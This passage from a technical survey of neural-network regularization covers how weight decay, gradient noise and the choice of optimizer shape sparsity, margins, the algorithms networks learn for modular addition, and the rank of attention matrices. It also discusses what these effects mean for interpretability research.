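A network with two neurons and a single input can show the effect. In this example, the input 1 has the target 1, and the input −1 has the target 0.1. One neuron has a positive incoming weight and responds only to the first input, and the other has a negative incoming weight and responds only to the second. With half the squared error as the loss and λ = 0.2, the first neuron's output on its input is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the second neuron's is zero because its target is below λ. If the incoming weights were fixed at 1 and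 −1 and the penalty applied only to the outgoing weights, the outputs would be the targets divided by 1 + λ, or 0.83 and 0.083, so both would remain nonzero.

A neuron's weights stay away from zero only if the neuron improves the fit enough to offset the penalty, as with a singular direction of a matrix product. A neuron that no training example activates doesn't improve the fit, so its weights shrink as e^(−λt) under gradient flow.

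### When the penalty favours fewer neurons

Weight decay can merge neurons as well as remove them. Suppose both coordinates of every training input are positive. Two neurons that compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) each have a penalty of 1, for a total of 2. A single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) gives the same output on all these inputs, and its incoming weights have length √2, so its penalty is 1.41. Weight decay therefore favours the merged neuron, but the two networks compute different functions. On the input (−1, 2), the two-neuron network outputs 2 and the merged neuron outputs 1.

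The penalty doesn't always reduce the number of neurons. Two copies of a neuron, each with half the outgoing weight, have the same total penalty as the original after rescaling to minimise it. In a network with one input, several different neurons can also have the same penalty as a single neuron. The graph of a·ReLU(wx + b) bends once, at x = −b/w, and its slope changes there by |a||w|. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the minimum penalty for a function is therefore the total change in its slope, regardless of the number of bends. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) prove this in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, with a correction that matters for steep functions that are nearly straight. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons to fit the same ten points. Both networks reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but computed different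 functions, because a gradual bend has the same penalty as a sharp one with the same total change in slope.

The result changes if the penalty includes the biases. The penalty on a neuron is then |a|√(w² + b²), which equals its slope change times √(1 + t²), where t is the position of its bend. For example, ReLU(x) and ½ReLU(x + 1) + ½ReLU(x − 1) differ only between −1 and 1, and both have a penalty of 1 when the biases are excluded. Including the biases raises the second function's penalty to 1.41 and leaves the first's at 1.

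*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) proves that penalizing the biases makes the smallest-norm fit unique when there is one input and the network can add a straight line without penalty. This fit has fewer bends than there are data points and, under some conditions on the data, the fewest of any function that fits. Without a penalty on the biases, some smallest-norm fits have infinitely many bends. The number of active neurons can therefore depend on whether an engineer applies weight decay to the biases, and Parhi and Nowak note that practice varies. Boursier and Flammarion expect penalizing the biases to matter less in practice, because gradient descent implicitly regularizes biases and weights alike.

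Neyshabur and colleagues show that, for any number of inputs, some minimum of the penalized loss uses at most one more neuron than there are training examples. With 50,000 training images, that limit is 50,001 neurons, far more than a typical layer has, so the theorem doesn't predict that any neurons will die in an ordinary image classifier.

### Zeros in individual weights

The same algebra applies to a single weight if the network stores it as a product uv, since ½(u² + v²) ≥ |uv|. The simplest such model is the diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, in which each input has its own pair of weights. Ziyin and Wang (2022) prove in *spred* that, for any differentiable loss, adding an L2 penalty on the factors gives the same local minima as adding a lasso penalty on the products, with |u| = |v| at each minimum.

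One proposal is to replace ordinary weights with such products whenever an engineer wants sparsity. In a regression test with a known lasso solution, this method matched the solution at every level of sparsity. Gradient descent applied directly to the lasso penalty never produced a sparse solution. One reason is that the slope of λ|w| switches between −λ and λ at w = 0, so steps of a fixed size keep jumping over zero.

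Kolb and colleagues write each weight as a product of D factors instead of two. When the factors have equal size, the average of their squares is |w|^(2/D), the same exponent that applies to singular values in a product of D matrices. With four factors, the penalty on a weight of 0.01 is a tenth of the penalty on a weight of 1. Sparse minima exist, but training may not reach one. In a small fully connected network with four factors per weight, a high learning rate gave a model with 99.4% of its weights at zero, while too low a learning rate gave no sparsity. The two models generalized equally well, so the task did not require sparsity.

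Adaptive learning rates can change the penalty itself. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning*, study weights stored as a power w = yᴷ, which behaves like a product of K equal factors. They rescale the gradient for each weight, and in one setting they compare the effect to that of AdamW. For K = 3, their formula in this setting gives a penalty proportional to

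¾|w|^(4/3) + (3/2)ε|w|^(2/3),

where ε is a small constant in the denominator of the rescaling. The first term has an exponent above 1, so its slope vanishes at zero and it only shrinks weights. Only the second term can produce zeros, and it is tiny if ε is. This agrees with the earlier calculation that AdamW at full convergence corresponds to a very weak L2 penalty. However, the rescaling here depends on the current weights, whereas Adam's depends on past gradients, so the formula is only a rough guide to AdamW.

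### Sparsity from small initial weights

A diagonal network can also become sparse without a penalty. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, so the two learned weights must satisfy 2p₁ + p₂ = 2. If the model stores p₁ and p₂ directly, gradient descent from zero reaches (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If it stores each one as a product of two equal factors, gradient flow gives

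dpᵢ/dt = 2pᵢxᵢr,

where r is the remaining error. The logarithm of p₁ then changes twice as fast as that of p₂, because the first input is twice as large. If both products start at p₀, p₂ equals √(p₁p₀) throughout training.

Starting from p₀ = 0.1, training ends at about (0.85, 0.29). Starting from 0.0001, it ends at about (0.995, 0.010). As p₀ approaches zero, the result approaches (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution. The second weight becomes small but never exactly zero, so whether it counts as a zero depends on the threshold. According to *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023), Woodworth and colleagues showed more generally that gradient flow on diagonal networks acts as though there were a lasso penalty as the initial weights approach zero. Xu and colleagues identify settings in which training without weight decay cannot reach a sparse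 solution.

This result doesn't carry over to ReLU networks in general. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that no non-trivial function of the weights describes exactly which solution gradient flow converges to for a single ReLU neuron. A general rule for networks with one hidden layer would have to cover this case, so gradient flow can't be minimizing a fixed measure of sparsity in all such networks.

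### Inactive filters in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, a filter is a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They counted a filter as inactive if its output never exceeded 10⁻¹² on any training image. The table gives averages over three runs, with a regularization strength of 0.0001 except in the last row.

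| Training method | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 penalty | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0% | 12.4% | 0% | 37.7% |
| Adam, L2 penalty | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, decoupled decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, no regularizer | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |

SGD also produced inactive filters when the L2 penalty was ten times stronger, but accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, 27% of filters were inactive and test error rose to 21.8%.

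The regularizer is clearly necessary for most of this sparsity, but the lasso argument alone can't explain the table. SGD and Adam with the same L2 penalty minimize the same total loss, yet SGD left no filters inactive and Adam left 71% inactive. The network also used batch normalization, which cancels the effect of rescaling all of a layer's weights. Training could therefore shrink those weights together without changing the fit, so there was no fixed penalty to weigh against a filter's usefulness.

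Mehta and colleagues instead attribute the inactive filters to rare gradients. A ReLU filter receives a gradient only from images that activate it, while weight decay acts at every step. In the later layers, filters trained with Adam responded to fewer images than those trained with SGD, so weight decay shrank them for more steps between useful updates.

Their decoupled decay removes 0.01% of each weight per step, as AdamW does with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1. A weight with no gradient therefore shrinks a thousandfold in about 69,000 steps, or 55 of the 325 epochs. An L2 penalty inside Adam works much faster. When the penalty makes up nearly all of the gradient, Adam divides the gradient by its own size, so the weight moves by about the full learning rate at each step. A weight of 1 then gets close to zero in about 1,000 steps. This difference in speed would explain why the L2 penalty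 left more inactive filters than decoupled decay.

The effect of batch size supports this account. With Adam and the L2 penalty on CIFAR-100, increasing the batch size from 20 to 160 images lowered the share of inactive filters from 57% to 29%. A larger batch is more likely to contain an image that activates a given filter. Mehta and colleagues kept the number of steps the same, so smaller batches didn't mean more steps of decay, unlike in the ResNet-18 sweeps of Galanti and colleagues.

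Removing the inactive filters from the CIFAR-100 network deleted 74% of its convolutional weights without changing the test error. The number of active filters depended on the network's size and, to some extent, on the task. On CIFAR-10, networks with 1,856, 960 and 480 filters had about 560, 470 and 370 active filters, with test errors of 10.5%, 11.0% and 13.4%. With images of the same objects, 70% of the filters were inactive when the background was plain and 57% when it was cluttered. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, almost every filter in the seven-layer design stayed active.

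### How gradient noise removes and duplicates neurons

If a ReLU neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, their gradients are zero on every batch, so SGD never changes them. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights also receive identical gradients and stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues call these sets of weights invariant sets and show that the noise in SGD can pull a network toward them.

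Near such a set, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average over many runs stays constant, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, so almost every run approaches zero. A sufficiently useful neuron avoids this because the gradient of the loss makes its weights grow faster than the noise shrinks them.

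For a single neuron with one input, a smooth activation function and random noise in the labels, Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove that the neuron is drawn to zero if

σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ².

Here σ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero, η is the learning rate and ζ measures the label noise. The right side is the size of the best linear fit to the data, so the neuron disappears when the signal is too weak relative to the noise. In a two-layer linear network, under some simplifying assumptions, label noise removes every singular value whose target is below ηζ²/2. An L2 penalty with λ = ηζ²/2 has the same threshold, and the average course of training is conjectured to be the same too. Training with label noise and no weight decay (λ = 0) could therefore lose the same weak directions as training with weight decay.

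The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Chen, Kunin and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and found large groups of nearly identical neurons in many layers. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. However, all these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005, and a higher learning rate also increases the decay per step.

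Adding more wrong labels, with the learning rate and weight decay fixed, also left fewer distinct neurons. This is better evidence that noise contributes, but wrong labels also weaken the average gradient that opposes weight decay. Changing the batch size had no consistent effect, although the theory implies that smaller batches should act like higher learning rates. Repeating the experiments without weight decay (λ = 0) would show how much of the effect noise produces by itself.

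### Dead neurons and scattered zeros

In an ordinary ReLU layer, the lasso-type penalty applies to whole neurons. It depends only on the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, so (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) receive the same penalty. For a single incoming weight wⱼ, the slope of the penalty is λ|a|wⱼ/‖w‖, which approaches zero as wⱼ does, as with an ordinary L2 penalty. So weight decay can explain a row of zeros for a dead neuron, or a column of zeros for an input that is always zero, but not zeros scattered through an otherwise dense matrix.

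This makes scattered zeros more informative than empty rows to someone tracing a circuit. If a live neuron has zero weights on a few inputs that vary in the data, this is some evidence that those inputs don't help it. The researcher would first have to rule out pruning, a lasso penalty, weights stored as products, and the mini-batch effect that Beneventano and colleagues found. An empty row shows only that the network no longer uses that neuron. The number of remaining rows is a poor measure of the task's complexity, since it changed with the optimizer and the width of the network in Mehta and colleagues' experiments.

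Researchers can also misread the live neurons. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) looks like a detector for a sum, but weight decay may have merged two separate detectors whose outputs added up to the same value on every training input. Testing inputs with one negative coordinate would show what the network now computes, but not whether it once had two detectors. If a researcher deletes only one of two identical neurons, the other still supplies half of their joint contribution, so the drop in performance understates how much the network relies on what they compute. Grouping neurons with nearly identical weights and deleting each group together avoids this problem.

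## Minimal norm, margins and the choice of algorithm

Gradient descent on a classification loss favours simple weights even without a penalty. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training slowly turns its weights toward a direction that fits the data with a small norm. Training with weak weight decay favours the same solutions and can reach them much sooner. In some networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime, the preference for a small norm also determines which algorithm the network learns, so structure that comes from a regularizer can still describe the computation accurately.

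### Margins in linear classifiers

Suppose a linear classifier scores an input x as w·x and predicts a class from the sign of the score. If the labels y are 1 and −1, then y(w·x) is positive whenever the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), falls as this product grows but never reaches zero. When some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it. The norm of w therefore grows without limit during training, and only the direction of w can converge.

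Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training set when w has norm 1. Maximizing it is equivalent to finding the smallest w for which y(w·x) is at least 1 for every example. The loss falls exponentially as y(w·x) grows, so late in training the examples closest to the boundary supply almost all of the gradient and determine the direction. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that the limit doesn't depend on the initial weights, or on the step size if it is small enough. In matrix factorization, the initial weights mattered a great deal.

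The convergence is extremely slow. Suppose two examples of the positive class have inputs (1, 0) and (2, 2). The smallest weights that give both a product of at least 1 are (1, 0). With the exponential loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₁−2w₂), gradient flow from zero makes w₁ grow roughly as ln t, while w₂ rises to (ln 7)/3, or about 0.65, and never shrinks. The weights approach the direction of (1, 0) only because w₁ keeps growing. At t = 1,000, the loss is about 0.001 and the weights are still 5.4 degrees from that direction. At t = 1,000,000, they are 2.7 degrees from it, so halving the angle requires squaring the training time. This matches the general rate of 1/ln t, which *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends to large step sizes.

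### Homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of this result to homogeneous deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order N if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^N. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property, with N equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li also assume that the loss has an exponential tail, as logistic loss and cross-entropy do, and that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their result for ReLU networks is for gradient flow, and their result for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network.

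The core of their proof fits in a few lines. Let ρ be the norm of the weights θ, qₙ the correctness score of example n, and L = Σe^(−qₙ) the loss. Because the network is homogeneous,

θ · dθ/dt = N Σ qₙe^(−qₙ) ≥ N L ln(1/L).

The loss falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which is at least (θ · dθ/dt)²/ρ². Together, these inequalities imply that ln ln(1/L) grows at least N times as fast as ln ρ, so the ratio

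ln(1/L)/ρ^N

never decreases. As the norm grows, this ratio approaches the margin, which for a homogeneous network is the smallest qₙ divided by ρ^N.

Lyu and Li conclude that every limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the problem "minimize the norm subject to every qₙ being at least 1". The KKT conditions, which are first-order conditions for an optimum, here require θ to be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of those qₙ that equal 1. A KKT point is guaranteed to have the smallest norm for linear classifiers, but not for deeper networks.

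A small example shows that a KKT point can be far from the optimum. Let f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, with one positive example at (2, 1). The smallest weights with a score of 1 use only the first input, with u₁ = v₁ ≈ 0.71, and their squares sum to 1. The point u₂ = v₂ = 1 with u₁ = v₁ = 0 also satisfies the KKT conditions, but its squares sum to 2. This point is not even a local minimum, because making u₁ and v₁ slightly positive allows a smaller norm. Gradient flow that starts with u₁ = v₁ = 0 keeps both weights at zero, since their gradients are zero.

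Practical training may also stop far from any limit. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with SGD at a constant learning rate, and after 10,000 epochs its margin was about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for double-precision numbers to represent. The constant-rate network had fitted the data long before its training ended, but most of the possible increase in its margin remained.

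### Vanishing weight decay

Weak weight decay also leads to margin maximization. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, cite a theorem by Wei and colleagues for homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy plus a penalty of λ times a power of the norm. As λ approaches zero, the margin of the global minimum approaches the largest possible margin, provided that some network has a positive margin. The theorem holds for any norm, so the choice of penalty determines which margin is maximized. However, it applies only to global minima, which training may not find. Lyu and Li's theorem describes where training goes, but it guarantees only a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem.

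This agreement depends on the exponential tail of the loss. With squared error, as in Razin and Cohen's counterexample, gradient descent and a weak penalty can lead to opposite kinds of solutions.

Training with weak weight decay and training without it can produce very different weights after a realistic amount of time, even when both have the same limit. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (2, 2), adding a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of squared weights gives a minimum at about (4.69, 0.073), only 0.9 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. Gradient flow gets close to this minimum within a few thousand units of time. Without the penalty, it would take until about t = 10¹⁸ to get within 0.9 degrees of the maximum-margin direction. In an ablation stopped at t = 10,000, the second weight would be 0.65 without weight decay and 0.073 with it.

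### Two ways to add modulo a prime

The task Morwani and colleagues study most closely is finding the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. Their network has one hidden layer, no biases, and neurons that square their input. Each neuron has a weight u_a for each value of the first number, a weight v_b for each value of the second, and an output weight w_c for each possible answer. It adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of answer c. The training set contains all p² pairs, so there are no unseen inputs to generalize to.

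One network that solves the task simply memorizes the addition table. For each pair, it has two neurons whose outputs cancel unless both numbers match, which makes 2p² neurons in total. Another network uses waves. If u, v and w are cosines of the same frequency k, with suitable phases, then multiplying out the square gives a term proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is largest when c is the correct answer. Summing it over the frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 gives (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −½ for every wrong one. The remaining terms cancel between neurons with different phases.

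Morwani and colleagues measure the size of a network by cubing the norm of each neuron's weights, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. They prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every network with the largest margin for this norm, each active neuron's three weight vectors are cosines with the same frequency and amplitude. The phases of u and v add up to the phase of w, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

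For p = 71, the theorem requires 280 neurons, and the largest margin is √(2/27)/(√71 × 70), or about 0.00046. The memorizing network has 10,082 neurons. Even with its weights rescaled to minimize the norm, its margin is only about 0.000076, a sixth of the maximum. The ratio of the maximum margin to the memorizing network's margin grows roughly as √p.

The proof also implies that all wrong answers have equal scores in a maximum-margin network, as they do in the memorizing network. If the two networks are scaled to have the same gap between right and wrong answers, they give identical probabilities for every pair. They then compute the same function by different algorithms, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

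### Why each neuron uses one frequency

The margin depends on the worst pair and the best wrong answer, which makes it awkward to maximize directly. Morwani and colleagues replace it with an average over all pairs and all wrong answers. This average is never smaller than the margin, and it is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. For one neuron, it equals

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j),

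where û, v̂ and ŵ are the discrete Fourier transforms of the weight vectors, which measure how much of each frequency they contain, and the sum runs over all non-zero j.

The norm limits the sum of the squares of these Fourier components, but each term of the average multiplies three of them, so the average is largest when a neuron uses only one frequency. If the neuron divides its squared norm equally between two frequencies, each contributes (½)^(3/2) of the original amount, and the total falls to 71%.

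Single-frequency neurons can then be combined into a network in which every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers get the same score. For this network the average equals the margin, so no network can have a larger margin. Any other network that reaches the same margin must also maximize the average, and so must consist of single-frequency neurons.

A neuron's contribution grows as the cube of its norm, so under the cubic norm, neurons of any relative size can be combined without loss. Under ordinary L2 regularization, putting all the weight into a single neuron would give the best average, but one neuron can't get every pair right. The proof therefore doesn't cover these squaring networks under ordinary weight decay.

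### How well trained networks match

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons for p = 71, using gradient descent and a penalty strength of 0.0001. Because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to speed up the later part of training. With squaring neurons and the cubic norm, the margin approached the theoretical maximum, and nearly all of the power in each neuron's input weights (the sum of the squared Fourier components) was at one frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, about 90% of the power was at one frequency. In both cases, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

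A researcher who finds these waves can correctly conclude that the network adds by combining rotations, but not that the task requires this algorithm, because the memorizing network also gets every pair right. In the earlier example f(x) = abx, the regularizer determined the balance between the two weights, so that balance gave no information about the function. Here the regularizer also favors some weights over others that compute the same function, but this time the difference in weights changes the steps of the computation.

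The same method can explain why some weights are zero. In another task, the network must compute the product of k particular inputs out of n, each 1 or −1. Morwani and colleagues use neurons that raise their input to the power k, and a norm matched to that power. They prove that in a maximum-margin network with at least 2^(k−1) neurons, every active neuron has zero weights on the irrelevant inputs and weights of equal size on the relevant ones. The task determines which inputs are relevant, but a network could still give the irrelevant ones large weights whose effects cancel between neurons, and the norm rules this out.

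*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers another explanation for the waves besides margin maximization, which is that a network with squaring neurons learns one frequency at a time during training. In one of its examples, each number is encoded as a shifted copy of a vector made of three cosines of different strengths, so the inputs favour those three frequencies. Both explanations could apply to the same network. The frequencies could be set early in training, and norm minimization could later remove what remains of the others. Morwani and colleagues used a penalty in these runs, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Grokking experiments that vary weight decay on modular addition test the role of weight decay more directly.

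### Different optimizers, different norms

Gradient descent takes the step of a given length that lowers the loss fastest, with length measured by the ordinary L2 norm. If length is instead measured by the largest absolute entry, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Adam behaves roughly like this. If length is measured by the largest singular value, the best step replaces the gradient matrix UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, which sets all the non-zero singular values to 1. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, approximates this step.

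The choice of norm can change the rank of the solution. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses a single training example with score 2W₁₁ + W₂₂, where W is a 2-by-2 matrix. The table shows the smallest W with a score of 1 under each of the two norms the paper compares, and under the nuclear norm.

| Norm to minimize | W₁₁ | W₂₂ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
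| Frobenius norm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.89 |
| Largest singular value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |

Minimizing a norm leads to low rank only for some norms. An L2 penalty on two multiplied matrices favours the rank-one solution, while the norm associated with Muon favours equal singular values.

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, showed that Muon with exact UVᵀ steps maximizes the margin relative to the largest singular value in linear classifiers. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend this to smooth homogeneous networks, where the relevant norm is the largest singular value in any layer for Muon and the largest absolute weight for Adam. They assume that the learning rate decays and the direction of the weights converges, and prove only that the limit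 is a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem. They also trained small networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Each type of optimizer reached the largest margin in its own norm, even with ReLU, which is not smooth enough for the main theorems.

Adam's norm, which limits only the largest weight, would probably change the waves in modular addition. Most of a cosine neuron's weights are below that limit and could be larger. Replacing every weight with its sign turns the cosines into square waves and, for large p, doubles the neuron's average contribution to the margin. A square wave has only about 81% of its power at its main frequency, so a single frequency per neuron would no longer be optimal. This calculation covers one neuron's average contribution, not the margin of a whole network, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion depends on the norm it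 uses.

### Small constants and small batches

The norm can also change late in training because of constants that usually have no effect, such as the one in Adam's denominator. Gronich and Vardi describe an earlier result by Wang and colleagues, who kept this constant in their analysis and found that a version of Adam maximizes the L2 margin. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, dividing by it rescales all of them equally, so Adam acts like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi set the constant to zero in their own theory. They argue that it is negligible in practice and that their limit is therefore more realistic.

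Wu and colleagues find the same effect in Muon. The usual implementation divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus 10⁻⁷, then approximates UVᵀ by applying a polynomial five times. For very small gradients, the two steps together only multiply the gradient by a constant. Wu and colleagues prove that in linear classification, with a suitable step size, this version of Muon maximizes the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. In the example above, W₁₁/W₂₂ therefore approaches 2 instead of 1. Without the added 10⁻⁷, five applications of the usual polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which maximizes neither margin.

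This limit may never matter in ordinary training. The polynomial has a slope of 3.4445 at zero, so five applications multiply very small singular values by about 485. They act linearly only when the gradient is well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Language models don't get near this point in pretraining because the same context can precede different words, which keeps the loss from approaching zero.

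*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that, without momentum, steepest descent methods can guarantee the expected margin only with full batches. It also gives a case where training with one example per batch converges to a fundamentally different solution. Adding momentum brings small-batch training close to the maximum margin but slows convergence.

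### AdamW and Muon with weight decay

Decoupled weight decay turns these norms into limits on the weights. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if full-batch AdamW converges under standard conditions on its settings, it reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the original loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The earlier equation for a point where AdamW stops, λw = −g/(|g| + c), shows why. When c = 0, every weight with a nonzero gradient must equal 1/λ or −1/λ.

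For λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which weights in a real model are unlikely to approach. If Adam's updates to a weight have an average square of 1 and are independent of the weight, Chou's balance formula with a learning rate of 0.001 gives a typical size of only 0.07. Decay balances the noise in the updates long before the weight reaches the limit. The theorem therefore does little to explain why stronger decay lowered the rank of attention products in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments. The approximation in which fluctuating gradients make AdamW act like an L2 penalty is a better explanation.

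*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves the corresponding result for Muon with exact UVᵀ steps. In the limit, the largest singular value of each matrix can't exceed 1/λ. This constraint doesn't push the matrices toward low rank. In an attention head, a product of any rank up to the head size can be factored within these limits if its largest singular value is at most 1/λ². The nuclear norm argument therefore doesn't apply to Muon, and low-rank attention products in a model trained with Muon would need a different explanation.

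## Changing the weight decay while keeping the training data fixed

Retraining a language or vision model on the same data with stronger weight decay usually lowers the rank of its weight matrices, often with little change in the loss, so the data alone do not determine the rank. The size of the drop varies widely. The usual setting of λ = 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank of attention products in one language model but left them almost at full rank in another. Two models with nearly the same loss can also compute different functions, so these experiments provide more evidence about the weights than about the computation.

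### Decay in the attention layers only

Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay only in the attention layers. Their smallest experiment used associative recall, in which a model reads twenty pairs of tokens, then sees the first token of one pair again and must produce the second. They trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers (the multilayer perceptrons that usually follow attention) with AdamW, and replaced 5% of the labels with random ones. Stronger weight decay in the attention layers lowered the pseudo-rank of both W_QK and W_VP.

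They then trained a language model with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a standard text dataset, following the published recipe for GPT-3. The pseudo-rank of both products again fell as the attention decay rose, and at λ = 0.1 it was noticeably lower than without decay. The table shows the effect on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). Each value is an average over five runs, with a standard error of at most 0.05.

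| Decay in MLP layers | Attention decay 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

With the MLP decay at 0.1, the rank changed substantially with the attention decay, but perplexity stayed between 11.67 and 11.72, a range hardly larger than the standard errors.

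Attention decay probably has a small real effect on quality, because a value of 0.1 gave the best result at all five levels of MLP decay that Kobayashi and colleagues tried. Raising it to 0.25 made perplexity slightly worse, which they interpret as damage from too much rank reduction. But the models at 0.25 did about as well as the models with no attention decay, so any damage only cancels the gain from 0.1. MLP decay mattered more, since raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 when attention decay was 0.1.

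The ranks followed the same pattern in a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet for 24 hours, where only the decay on the attention matrices varied. The rest of the network kept its usual decay in all three experiments, so the change in rank must come from the decay on the attention matrices, either directly or through its effect on how those matrices learn.

### Balanced factors in LLaMA 2

Retraining a large model at several decay strengths takes a lot of compute, so Kobayashi and colleagues looked for signs of the same mechanism in the released weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. An L2 penalty on two factors equals a nuclear norm penalty on their product when the factors are balanced. In the first head of each layer, the squared norm of each row of W_Q was mostly close to that of the matching row of W_K, and the same was true of W_V and P. Across all heads, the nuclear norm of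 each product also nearly equaled half the sum of its factors' squared norms. A pretrained Vision Transformer gave similar results.

This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiments, because untrained weights would also pass the test. Each LLaMA 2 head maps vectors of length 4,096 to vectors of length 128. If the entries of both factors are random with the same variance, the squared norm of a row typically differs from its expected value by only about 2%, and the two sides of the nuclear norm comparison differ by about 1%. Gradient flow without weight decay would preserve this near-balance. Adam does not preserve it exactly, so finding the factors close to balanced after long training is still informative. But balanced factors can have a product of any rank up to the head size, so the test doesn't show that weight decay lowered the rank of LLaMA 2's attention products.

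### Four other kinds of network

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of architectures in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They trained a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a UNet (a convolutional network) to generate handwritten digits, an LSTM (a recurrent network) to recognize speech, and a 12-layer transformer on Wikipedia text. For each, they tried values of λ from 0 to 10 and averaged the results over three random seeds. More decay led to lower rank in all four networks, and training could still reach a low loss at fairly high decay.

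At the highest weight decay settings, the weights collapsed toward zero. The λ at which this happened varied between models, partly because the same λ shrinks weights by different amounts depending on the learning rate. VGG-16 used SGD with an initial learning rate of 0.1, so λ = 0.1 shrinks its weights by about 1% per step. The transformer used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, so it would need a λ of about 17 to shrink its weights as fast. These experiments produced the norm collapse mentioned earlier, which the 2026 thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also reports.

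The measured ranks are not comparable with those from the attention experiments, partly because Yunis and colleagues use the entropy of the normalized singular values, divided by the exact rank, instead of the exponential of the entropy. A modest change in their measure can correspond to a large change in effective rank. If a matrix has 768 equal singular values and half of them shrink almost to zero, the usual effective rank falls by 50%, but the entropy falls only from 6.64 to 5.95, or about 10%.

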